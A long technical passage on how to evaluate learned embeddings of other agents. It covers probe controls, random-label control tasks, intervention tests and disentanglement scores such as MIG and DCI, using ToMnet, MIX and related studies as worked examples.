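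1. The experimenter trains the modeller and then freezes it. If its weights could still change, the probe's training signal might write the cost into the embedding.
2. The modeller embeds every agent from the same number of past episodes, and the experimenter pairs each embedding with the agent's true cost.
3. The experimenter divides the agents into training, validation and test groups, and keeps all of an agent's episodes in one group.
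4. The probe, for instance a logistic regression, learns to predict cost from the embeddings of the training agents. The validation agents serve to choose the penalty on its weights.
5. The probe predicts the cost of the test agents, and the experimenter compares its accuracy with that of the controls.

The simplest control is to guess the most common value. In one of ToMnet's experiments, a fifth of the planning agents had the high cost, so always guessing "low" would be right 80 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 90 per cent is less impressive there than it would be if the two costs were equally common.

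Splitting the data only by episode makes the test too easy. If the same agent appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn where that agent's embeddings lie and assign the right cost to that region, without finding anything that high-cost agents have in common. A stricter test uses agents that are new to the probe and, ideally, to the modeller too.

The number of test agents also limits the precision of the result, however many episodes each agent contributes. With 40 test agents and ten episodes each, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points if all 400 embeddings count as independent cases. If each agent's ten embeddings are nearly identical, there are effectively only 40 cases, and the standard error is about 6 points. The difference between two modellers whose probes score 80 and 85 per cent may then be due to chance.

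### An untrained encoder as a control

To find out what the encoder's training contributed, the experimenter trains a new probe on embeddings from an untrained, randomly initialised encoder with the same architecture. This control probe often scores well above chance, especially if the encoder is recurrent.

A made-up example with a single recurrent unit shows why. At each step the unit halves its previous value and adds 0.1 if the opponent bets. One opponent bets at random on 20 per cent of steps and another on 60 per cent, so the unit's average value is 0.04 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A classifier with a threshold of 0.08 identifies the opponent correctly about 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, although the unit has learned nothing and only keeps a fading count of recent bets. An untrained LSTM does something similar, because the gate that sets how much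 of the old value is kept usually starts near one half. It also has many units that weight the inputs differently, so a classifier has more features to use.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) used this control to test for opponent identity in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, MIX, helps a learning agent play against others. Its four recurrent encoders receive only what the learning agent observes and does, and learn to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states of the game and the learning agent's own future rewards. Another layer, trained together with the agent's policy, weights their outputs and adds them into one embedding. They found that a probe recovered more information distinguishing opponents from this embedding than from a randomly initialised encoder.

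In Kuhn poker, one of the paper's four environments, a classifier would have to distinguish six training opponents, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time if they are equally common. The opponents differ in how often they bet with a jack after the other player checks and how often they call a bet with a queen. An episode lasts 33 to 50 hands, and the learning agent sees the opponent's card after each one. This is far more evidence than the single hands from which Wang and colleagues identified poker agents. Even so, an opponent holds a jack in only about 13 hands out of 40. If the learning agent checks in half of those, the episode contains six or seven hands from which to estimate how often the opponent bets with a jack, and the estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.2. Even a perfect classifier would therefore sometimes confuse similar opponents.

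The comparison with the random encoder supports the claim that training added information about the opponent, but it doesn't show how well the embedding would describe a new opponent. A classifier can only identify opponents from its training data, so its data has to be split by episode rather than by opponent. In Kuhn poker, it would be easy to test new opponents as well, because the experimenters know both probabilities for every opponent. A probe could be trained to predict these probabilities on the six training opponents, then tested on the six unseen opponents that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also created. With only six training cases, however, it would be better to generate more opponents first.

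The test also does not show that the policy uses the information that identifies the opponent. MIX does better than an agent without an opponent model even when both observe the opponents fully, which suggests that something in the embedding helps the policy, but it may not be the identifying information.

A random encoder can also beat a trained one. Training may remove a factor that doesn't help prediction, while an untrained network still preserves some of it. Such a result would be evidence about what the training objective rewards, not a reason to prefer the untrained encoder.

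### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector in the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in per cent.

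| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but it learns the random ones almost as well, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the probe to ten units removes much of the memorising and barely lowers its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

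Selectivity can also rank two representations in the opposite order from accuracy. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have had higher accuracy because it makes the identity of the word easier to read. Similarly, one modeller could score higher than another merely because it makes individual agents easier to recognise.

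To adapt the control task to agents, the experimenter gives each agent a random label and keeps it the same in all of that agent's episodes, so agents correspond to words and episodes to occurrences of a word. When the data is split by episode, accuracy on these labels measures how well the probe can do by recognising individual agents. When the data is split by agent, no probe can do better than chance on average, because a new agent's random label is unrelated to the labels of the others. Splitting by agent therefore already rules out this kind of memorising, and the control task is mainly useful where such a split isn't possible, as in the test of opponent identity.

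How much a probe can memorise depends on both the probe and the size of the embedding. A classical result is that a linear classifier with d inputs and a constant term has a 50% chance of perfectly fitting random binary labels on 2(d + 1) points in general position. That is 18 agents for an embedding of eight numbers and about 2,000 for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. If two modellers have embeddings of very different sizes and the experimenter splits the data by episode, the modeller with the larger embedding has an advantage unrelated to what it learned about agents.

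A more careful shuffle can control for correlated factors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will let the model recover the answer when transplanted. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they relied on more than position.

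The same shuffle would expose the misleading probe in the earlier example, which scored 90 per cent on cost although the embeddings stored only the goal. If the experimenter shuffles the costs among agents with the same goal, goal and cost still match in 90 of 100 agents, so a new probe trained on the shuffled costs also scores about 90 per cent. The difference between the two scores is zero, as it should be, because the embedding holds nothing about cost beyond what can be inferred from the goal.

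*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, uses an error-based version for continuous factors. It trains the probe on shuffled target values and averages the error over ten repetitions, so that the result doesn't depend on a single shuffle. The score is 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task). If a probe misses the real field of view by 0.5 squares on average and the shuffled one by 2, the score is 0.75.

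*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a good reason not to rely on selectivity too heavily. It introduces a probe that puts the task to the language model through a prompt. This probe got 74.5 per cent of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A probe can only attach a random tag to a word if the representation reveals which word it is. For agents, a high score on random labels likewise requires an embedding that identifies individuals, which the modeller's designers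 may have wanted.

### The choice of probe

The form of a probe determines what it can detect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), for example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, a text picture of an entire maze, measuring between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then tried to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations.

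Each probe took as input the activations at three fixed marker tokens, just before the model began to reason, joined with the coordinates (x, y) of one square. It classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or outside the maze. A two-layer probe with 1,024 hidden units was right about 70 per cent of the time, with a maximum of 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 mazes. A linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time. The two-layer probe's map was blurred, with several squares around the true goal marked as the goal. But its best guess for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes.

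Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but the way they set up the probe could also explain it. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and the cell's coordinates, x and y. To label a row of open floor with the goal at x = 4 correctly, the probe must score "goal" above "open" at 4 and below it at both 3 and 5. But the difference between two weighted sums changes by the same amount at every step along the row, so if it is positive at 4, it is also positive at 3 or 5. The linear probe therefore fails even if the model encodes the goal's x-coordinate linearly, with one activation exactly equal to it. The two-layer probe can compute the distance between x and the stored coordinate and answer "goal" when it is near zero.

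We therefore can't tell from the 39 per cent whether the model's encoding is linear. A better test would be to train a linear probe to predict the goal's two coordinates from the activations alone, or to train a separate linear probe for each square.

A flexible probe raises the opposite worry, that the probe computes the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues addressed this when they decoded the model's next ten moves. Their decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to compute the later ones. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They argue that a larger decoder should do better if it is solving the maze itself, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. Just before the model gave its answer, the two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the one-layer decoder. The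 argument has some force, but a four-layer decoder trained on only 3,000 runs might also do worse because it overfits.

The study is about how GPT-OSS-20B, the acting agent, represents its own goal and its own map of the maze. There is no other agent for it to model, so the findings are not evidence about how modellers represent the agents they observe. The point about probes still applies to agent models. A linear probe is the right one if someone plans to read the embedding by eye or feed it to a simple learner. To find out whether the information is there at all, the experimenter should also try a small non-linear probe. Some disentanglement scores also rely on probes, so they depend on the same choice.

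### Changing the embedding to test for use

The natural test for use is to change the factor in the embedding while leaving everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Suppose that a linear probe reads a factor from the embedding e as r = w·e + b. To move the reading from r to a target value t by the smallest possible change, the experimenter replaces e with

e′ = e + (t − r) w / ‖w‖².

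For example, modellers A, B and C from the first section all predict that the agent (+1, +1) turns left with a probability of 95 per cent and the agent (+1, −1) with 73 per cent. The experimenter sets the cost in the first agent's embedding to −1. In A, the point (1, 1) moves to (1, −1). In B, (0, 1.41) moves to (1.41, 0), and in C, (1, 0.1) moves to (1, −0.1). Each prediction falls from 95 to 73 per cent, the value for a real agent with the same goal and the other cost. A crossed population always contains such an agent, so the experimenter knows what the prediction should be.

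The size of the change matters. If the experimenter instead moves every embedding one unit in the direction of lower cost, A's prediction falls to 88 per cent and C's to 0.1 per cent. C stores cost on a scale ten times smaller, so the same change produces an agent with a cost of −9, far outside the population's range. An experimenter who missed this might conclude that C relies on cost much more than A does.

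An intervention also needs controls. One is to change the embedding by the same amount in a random direction, which shows how much the prediction changes from the disturbance alone. Another is to check whether predictions that shouldn't depend on the factor stay the same.

If changing the embedding along a probe's direction has little effect on the prediction, the modeller may still use the factor. A probe finds the direction from which a factor is easiest to predict, which need not be the direction that the rest of the network uses. Suppose an embedding contains two copies of the cost, a noisy one that the prediction net uses and a clean one that it ignores. The probe will learn to use the clean copy, so changing the embedding along the probe's direction will barely change the prediction, even though the prediction depends on the cost.

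A simpler intervention, which needs no probe, is to keep the present situation fixed and replace one agent's embedding with another's. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) defines a measure of this kind for acting agents with memory. It sums the absolute differences between the action probabilities after two different histories, given the same observation. The sum ranges from 0, when the history makes no difference, to 2, when the two sets of likely actions don't overlap. For modeller A, starting from the agent (+1, +1), swapping in an agent with the other cost gives about 0.4, and swapping in one with the other goal gives about 1.4, so A's prediction depends on both factors, but more on the goal.

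Galozy also shows how dependence can weaken while performance looks stable. In one experiment, an agent saw a signal, waited through some distracting steps, and then had to choose the action that matched it. Galozy trained the agents with both signals equally common until the measure was above 1.9, and then continued training with one signal appearing 98 per cent of the time. The reward under this new mix stayed close to the best possible, but the measure fell to 1.37 on average. The internal states for the two signals also moved closer together without merging, so a probe might still have distinguished them. The same could plausibly happen to a modeller trained on a population in which nearly all agents have the same movement cost.

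### What interventions have found

In the maze study, the agent's moves fit the decoded map fairly well. On average, 82.5 per cent were the best possible moves on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The 57.9 per cent figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a map with random errors would also make some mistakes look correct.

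To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a maze, moved the goal or the agent, ran it again, and copied activations from one run into the other. This changed the model's choice of move only when they copied all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the action. Copying a single layer at the marker tokens, where the probes had found the map, had no effect, possibly because the model can still draw on the maze description in the prompt and doesn't need the map at those tokens. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link open. So far, the study gives much stronger evidence that the map can be decoded from the activations than that the model uses it.

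*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a similar outcome in an experiment closer to agent modelling. It is a post on a researcher's own website and was not peer reviewed, so its numbers deserve less weight than those of the published studies. Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid and have to reach goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Each receives only its own goal, and they lose points if they collide. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor the partner was heading for with an F1 score of 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

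The researcher then added the probe's direction for a given corridor to the agent's memory during play. The probabilities of the next move shifted slightly, but the agent behaved much as before. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. According to the post, the policy may extract the partner's intent from different directions than the probe does, or from many weak ones at once.

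The results have other possible explanations. By the fifth step, the partner's position may reveal its corridor, so the probe may be reading that position rather than an inference about intent. A second probe trained on the visible positions alone would help settle this, but the post doesn't report one. The agent may also have had little reason to react to a changed belief about the partner, because its own path may have been clear whichever corridor the partner took. A better test would use only moments when the right move depends on the partner's goal. The researcher also points out that the two agents shared one network, so what looks like a model of the partner may be a by-product of their shared weights.

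The same post includes an intervention that did change behaviour. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, adding a direction associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points. The researcher could not say exactly why. Almost any large disturbance can make an agent play worse, so a drop in score is weak evidence that the agent uses the concept of a dish.

The evidence that a model uses what it represents is better for language models that answer questions about what characters in a story believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B stories about people with false beliefs. They trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and found separate representations of what the character believed and what was true. Pushing the activations along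 the probes' directions changed how well the models answered, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. This makes it less likely that the directions were a quirk of the training stories. However, changes in wording that should not matter also shifted the representation of the character's belief, while the representation of the truth was fairly stable.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same approach to models that take video of a 2D grid world. It trains a probe on every attention head, selects the heads whose probes are most accurate, and shifts their activations in the direction given by the probe's decision boundary. The paper says beliefs were easy to find in the models' last layers partly because the grid is simple, so they may be harder to find with richer scenes.

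Better answers after an intervention don't show what the intervention changed inside the model. Chulo and Joshi, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), steered Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, on 1,000 questions about characters' beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. They then applied probes for 45 kinds of mental activity to the model with and without steering. With steering, the readings for perceiving and valuing emotions went up, and those for questioning and for narrowing down to one answer went down. Chulo and Joshi conclude that the model succeeds through emotional understanding rather than analysis. But the steering changed many readings at once, and the experiment doesn't isolate which change improved the answers. A more convincing test would steer the model towards attributing a particular false belief to a character,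 then check that its answers about the character follow that belief while its answers about the facts stay the same.

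## Disentanglement: whether different properties are stored separately

To change one property of an agent without changing the others, an experimenter needs an embedding that stores that property separately. If lowering the agent's penalty for moving also changes which object it prefers, the experimenter can't tell which change altered the prediction. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which each coordinate of the embedding depends on only one property.

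Disentanglement is easy to confuse with *completeness*, the degree to which each factor is stored in only one coordinate. An embedding that stores the goal twice and the cost once, as (g, g, c), is fully disentangled but not complete. *Informativeness* is how accurately a probe can predict the factors from the whole embedding, however they are arranged. In the running example, the one-coordinate embedding 2g + c has a different value for each of the four agents, so it is fully informative. It is also complete, because each factor is stored in only one coordinate, but it is not disentangled, because that coordinate mixes the two factors.

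### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score called the *mutual information gap* (MIG). The entropy H(v) of a factor v measures the uncertainty about its value: 1 bit for two equally common values, 2 bits for four. The mutual information I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows the coordinate z. For each factor, the experimenter finds the coordinate with the most mutual information, subtracts the mutual information of the second-best coordinate, and divides by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average over the K factors:

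MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the best and second-best coordinates for the factor vₖ. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In modeller A, the first coordinate of the four agents' mean embeddings carries 1 bit about the goal and nothing about the cost, and the second coordinate does the reverse, so MIG is 1. In B, the first coordinate is 1.41 for one agent, −1.41 for another, and 0 for the other two, which have opposite goals. It identifies the goal for only half the agents, so it carries 0.5 bit about the goal, and by the same reasoning 0.5 bit about the cost. The second coordinate carries the same amounts, so neither factor has a gap and MIG is 0. C scores 1, like A, because mutual information doesn't depend on scale. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best coordinate's mutual information to penalise rotated axes and unnecessary copies.

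Real embeddings are continuous, so the mutual information has to be estimated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) estimates it for image models in four steps.

1. Embed 10,000 examples with the frozen encoder.
2. Divide the range of each coordinate into 20 bins.
3. Count how often each bin occurs together with each value of a factor, and compute the mutual information from the counts.
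4. Take the gap for each factor, divide by its entropy and average.

Obtaining 10,000 trained agents is harder than obtaining 10,000 images. With 120 agents spread evenly over 20 bins, each bin holds about six agents, which rarely divide evenly among four preferred objects. A coordinate of pure noise will therefore seem to carry about 0.4 of the 2 bits, and a perfect embedding will score only about 0.8 on that factor. Using fewer bins reduces the bias. Recomputing the score with the factor's values shuffled among the agents shows roughly how much bias remains.

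Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 50 bins for one dataset and 20 for another. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides the gap by the sum of the factor's mutual information with all coordinates instead of by the factor's entropy. If one coordinate carries 0.2 bit about a binary cost and the others carry nothing, the original formula gives 0.2 for that factor and the variant gives 1, although the embedding has lost most of the information about the cost.

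Some encoders produce a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and pass a random draw from that distribution to the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues scored the draws, and Locatello and colleagues scored the means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both, and the scores from draws are lower because of the noise. Scoring the means would hide a weakness in modeller C, which stores the cost as ±0.1. Suppose that every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the draws are scored, A still scores 1, but the noise is as large as C's values for the cost, so only about 0.49 bit of information about the cost survives and C's MIG falls to about 0.74.

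### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed a separate score for each of the three properties, together known as DCI. Locatello and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. For each factor, train a probe on the embeddings and extract the importance of each coordinate to its predictions. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test examples. The importances form a matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of coordinate j for factor i.
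2. For disentanglement, divide each column of R by its sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ. The score of coordinate j is Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, which is 1 minus the entropy of its shares. The overall score is D = Σⱼ ρⱼDⱼ, where the weight ρⱼ is coordinate j's share of all the importance in R, so unused coordinates count for nothing.
3. For completeness, divide each row by its sum instead to get shares Qᵢⱼ. The score of factor i is Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ, and the overall score is the average over factors.
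4. Informativeness is the probes' prediction error on the test examples.

The scores stay between 0 and 1 if step 2 uses the number of factors as the base of the logarithm and step 3 uses the number of coordinates.

In A, each coordinate matters for only one factor, so D and C are both 1. In B, a linear probe gives both coordinates equal weight for both factors. Every share is one half and the entropy is 1, so D and C are both 0. A single decision tree gives a slightly different result because it has to split on one of B's coordinates first. That split removes a third of the uncertainty as the tree measures it, and a split on the other coordinate removes the rest. The shares are then 1/3 and 2/3, and completeness rises to 0.08.

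The table also includes the two embeddings from the start of this section, where 2g + c is given a constant second coordinate. We assume that a probe divides importance equally between equally useful coordinates.

| Embedding | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (g, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: A rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: (g, 0.1c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal stored twice: (g, g, c) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
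| Both factors in one number: (2g + c, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MIG tracks completeness more closely than disentanglement, although it is known as a measure of disentanglement. It gives the maximum score to an embedding that stores every property in the same coordinate. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies MIG to sequences, warns that this can happen when the penalty on the embedding is strong and the data are simple, and excludes such cases from its experiments. MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the image models trained by Locatello and colleagues similarly, so large disagreements may be uncommon. Computing both takes little extra work and would show whether they disagree.

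### ToMnet with a bottleneck

The best-known case of disentanglement in a modeller comes from ToMnet's experiment on trained agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues created 120 training agents, one for each combination of three species, four preferred objects and ten random seeds, then used ten more seeds to create 120 test agents. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an extra object called the subgoal and another for consuming its preferred object. Consuming any object other than the subgoal ended the episode, so the agent had to visit the subgoal first to earn both rewards.

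The species differed in what they could see and remember. Blind agents received only their previous action and reward, but had a memory. Sighted agents without memory reacted only to the 5-by-5 grid of squares currently around them. The third species had both this view and a memory. ToMnet received four past episodes of each agent.

The eight-number embedding showed no visible structure until Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the information it could carry. They replaced each number with a normal distribution, so that the character net produced a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and the rest of the network received a random draw. The training loss gained a penalty for the distance of each distribution from a standard normal one, which for a single coordinate is

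½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every agent, in which case the coordinate carries no information about any of them. Encoding information increases the penalty, so ToMnet learns to do so only where the information improves prediction. Rabinowitz and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a factor β, which they raised from 0 to 0.01 over the first 500,000 of 2 million training steps. They penalised the mental-state embedding in the same way.

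This explains why the embedding became smaller, but not why it put different factors on different axes. One likely reason is that the noise is independent in each coordinate. Suppose one factor needs precise storage, with σ = 0.1, while σ = 0.5 is enough for another. On separate axes, the σ terms of the penalty total 2.1. If the embedding rotates the factors by 45 degrees, both coordinates carry some of the precise factor, so both need σ = 0.1 and the total rises to 3.6. The rotation doesn't change the total of the μ² terms. If both factors need the same precision, the penalty is the same for both arrangements, so it doesn't favor separate axes.

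On the test agents, two of the eight coordinates separated the three species and two others separated the preferred objects. The remaining four stayed at the standard normal for every agent, a sign of spare capacity. The sighted agents without memory also fell into two groups, which Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. The researchers compared ToMnet's predictions at the centres of the groups and found that one group explored the board clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agents had learned the two classic ways to get through a maze without memory, following the right wall or following the left. A score based on a fixed list of factors would have given ToMnet no credit for separating these groups.

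In a second population, the agents also differed in field of view. Two coordinates represented field of view and three represented the preferred object. The four preferences formed a rough tetrahedron, which had the same shape for every field of view. This is stronger evidence of separation than distinct clusters would be, because it shows that the representation of preference didn't depend on field of view.

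The evidence is visual, since Rabinowitz and colleagues coloured plots of the embeddings by species and preference but did not compute a disentanglement score. Separation was also easier than usual in this population because each trained network appeared with all four preferences, so preference was unrelated to the agents' other habits.

MIG might have been low for this embedding. If four preferences sit at the corners of a square, each of the two coordinates carries at least 1 of the 2 bits, and both carry the same amount, so the gap is zero. DCI disentanglement would still be 1 if neither coordinate encoded anything else. A factor with several unordered values often needs more than one coordinate, and in that case a fair score has to be computed over those coordinates as a group.

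### Blind agents as a hard case

ToMnet correctly left the preference coordinates of blind agents at the standard normal, since their behaviour reveals no preference. MIG, however, penalises this. A perfect embedding could have one coordinate for the three species and another for the preferred object, with all blind agents at 0 on the second. The second coordinate then gives the preferred object only for sighted agents, so it carries 1.33 of the 2 bits of information about preference and scores 0.67. It also reveals whether an agent is blind, which is 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information about species. The normalised gap between the two coordinates for species therefore shrinks to 0.42, and MIG, the average of the two scores, is 0.54.

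If a worse modeller gives each blind agent a random preference, the second coordinate no longer reveals which agents are blind, so the score for species rises to 1. The score for preference falls to 0.40, but the overall MIG rises to 0.70, so the modeller scores higher by making up preferences than by representing them as unknown.

The solution is to score the preference only among agents whose behaviour can show it. The perfect embedding scores 1 when only the two sighted species are included. The experimenter can check separately that blind agents with different nominal preferences get the same embedding.

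### Factors in sequences

Most disentanglement scores come from research on still images. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for sequences, which are closer to records of behaviour. It has four video datasets, one of melodies and one of air-quality measurements. Some factors are static, such as the identity of a character in a video, and others change over time, such as the character's pose. ToMnet has a similar split between its character embedding and its mental-state embedding.

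Barami and colleagues let a factor occupy several coordinates, which suits cases like ToMnet's four preferences. Researchers had mostly worked out by hand which coordinates belong to which factor, but the benchmark automates this in two ways. The first trains a classifier for each factor and uses each coordinate's importance to the classifier. The second swaps a set of coordinates between two examples, decodes the result, and uses a separately trained judge to identify which factor changed. For an existing model called SKD, automatic matching scored slightly higher than manual matching, with 0.70 versus 0.69 for swapping factors and 0.71 versus 0.67 for sampling new ones.

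The benchmark computes up to ten scores for each model. Three are versions of DCI, applied to the whole latent sequence flattened into one vector. Others test control by swapping or resampling one factor's coordinates and checking that only that factor changes. Three more check whether static properties stay constant throughout a generated video.

The swap test also works well for modellers. In A, giving the agent (+1, +1) the second coordinate of the agent (−1, −1) produces the embedding of (+1, −1), so only the cost changes. The same swap in B produces the embedding of (−1, −1), so both factors change. The experimenter should choose the coordinates using one set of agents and run the test on another, because a search over many sets of coordinates can find one that passes by chance.

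The benchmark's datasets contain moving shapes and characters, but not agents whose goals have to be inferred from their choices. A method's rank on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would separate goals from costs.

### Whether training can separate the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can reliably find disentangled factors from observations alone. Suppose two properties of agents vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are also independent and normal, but each depends on both original properties. A population described by the new quantities would produce exactly the same observations, so a learner that receives only the observations can't know which description the experimenter has in mind.

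The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. The proof converts each factor separately into a normal variable, rotates the results with a matrix that has no zero entries, and converts them back. Infinitely many rotations meet this condition, and each produces new factors that have the same distribution as the old ones, but with every new factor depending on every old one.

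Binary factors have no density, so the theorem doesn't cover the four agents, but a similar ambiguity applies to them. Replacing the cost c with the product gc, which records whether goal and cost have the same sign, gives a pair (g, gc) with the same distribution as (g, c): two independent binary values. The distribution therefore gives no reason to treat "low cost" as a more natural property than "cost matches goal". But gc carries no information about the goal alone or the cost alone, and the MIG of (g, gc) is 0.5.

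A learner can still succeed if it has suitable assumptions or additional information. Modellers have some of both, because they know which episodes come from the same agent and receive events in order. Locatello and colleagues list grouping and temporal structure among the promising sources of help, but neither guarantees disentanglement.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods for disentangling images at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Settings that did best on one dataset helped little on another. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent on the original dataset with a new seed.

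Higher disentanglement also did not reliably help a classifier learn the factors from fewer labels. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result, because few of their models were well disentangled. The methods are from 2018 or earlier and the data are images, so the percentages may differ for modellers. The effect of the random seed is still a good reason to train each modeller several times before concluding that one disentangles better than another.

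Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. They consider a learner that receives noisy, distorted observations of a hidden state with D dimensions and must answer N yes/no questions about it at once. Each answer depends on which side of a straight boundary the state lies on. They prove that any learner that gives the correct probability for every answer must internally represent its best estimate of the state.

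The proof works like locating a point from its distances to several lines. With noisy observations, the probability of "yes" depends on how far the estimate is from the boundary. Suppose that the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first question is whether x₁ > 0, and the second is whether x₁ + x₂ > 0. Answers of 84 and 50 per cent put the estimate one standard deviation beyond the first boundary and exactly on the second, so x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.1. Without noise, both answers would be 0 or 100 per cent and would reveal only the side. For N boundaries with normals in the rows of a matrix C and offsets b, the estimate after t observations with noise σ is

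μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ[(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Ŷ) + b],

where Ŷ contains the learner's probabilities and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the output layer uses a function like the logistic one, the estimate is approximately a linear function of the learner's internal state.

The results don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and use different meanings of "disentangled".

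| | Locatello and colleagues | Vafidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Observations only | Observations and answers to at least D questions |
| Assumptions about the problem | Independent factors with a density | Noise; straight boundaries whose normals span all D dimensions |
| Assumptions about the learner | None | Correct probabilities for every question |
| Meaning of "disentangled" | Each coordinate changes with one factor | Factors lie along orthogonal directions, which need not be the axes |
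| Result | Not possible in general | A linear readout of the factors exists, with orthogonal directions guaranteed as N becomes much larger than D |

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on small recurrent networks. They trained a linear probe on three quadrants of a two-dimensional state space and tested it on the fourth. It explained 96 per cent of the variance there, compared with 97 per cent for a probe trained on all four. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than dimensions. More noise during training made the networks less accurate on the questions themselves but improved the probe's generalisation.

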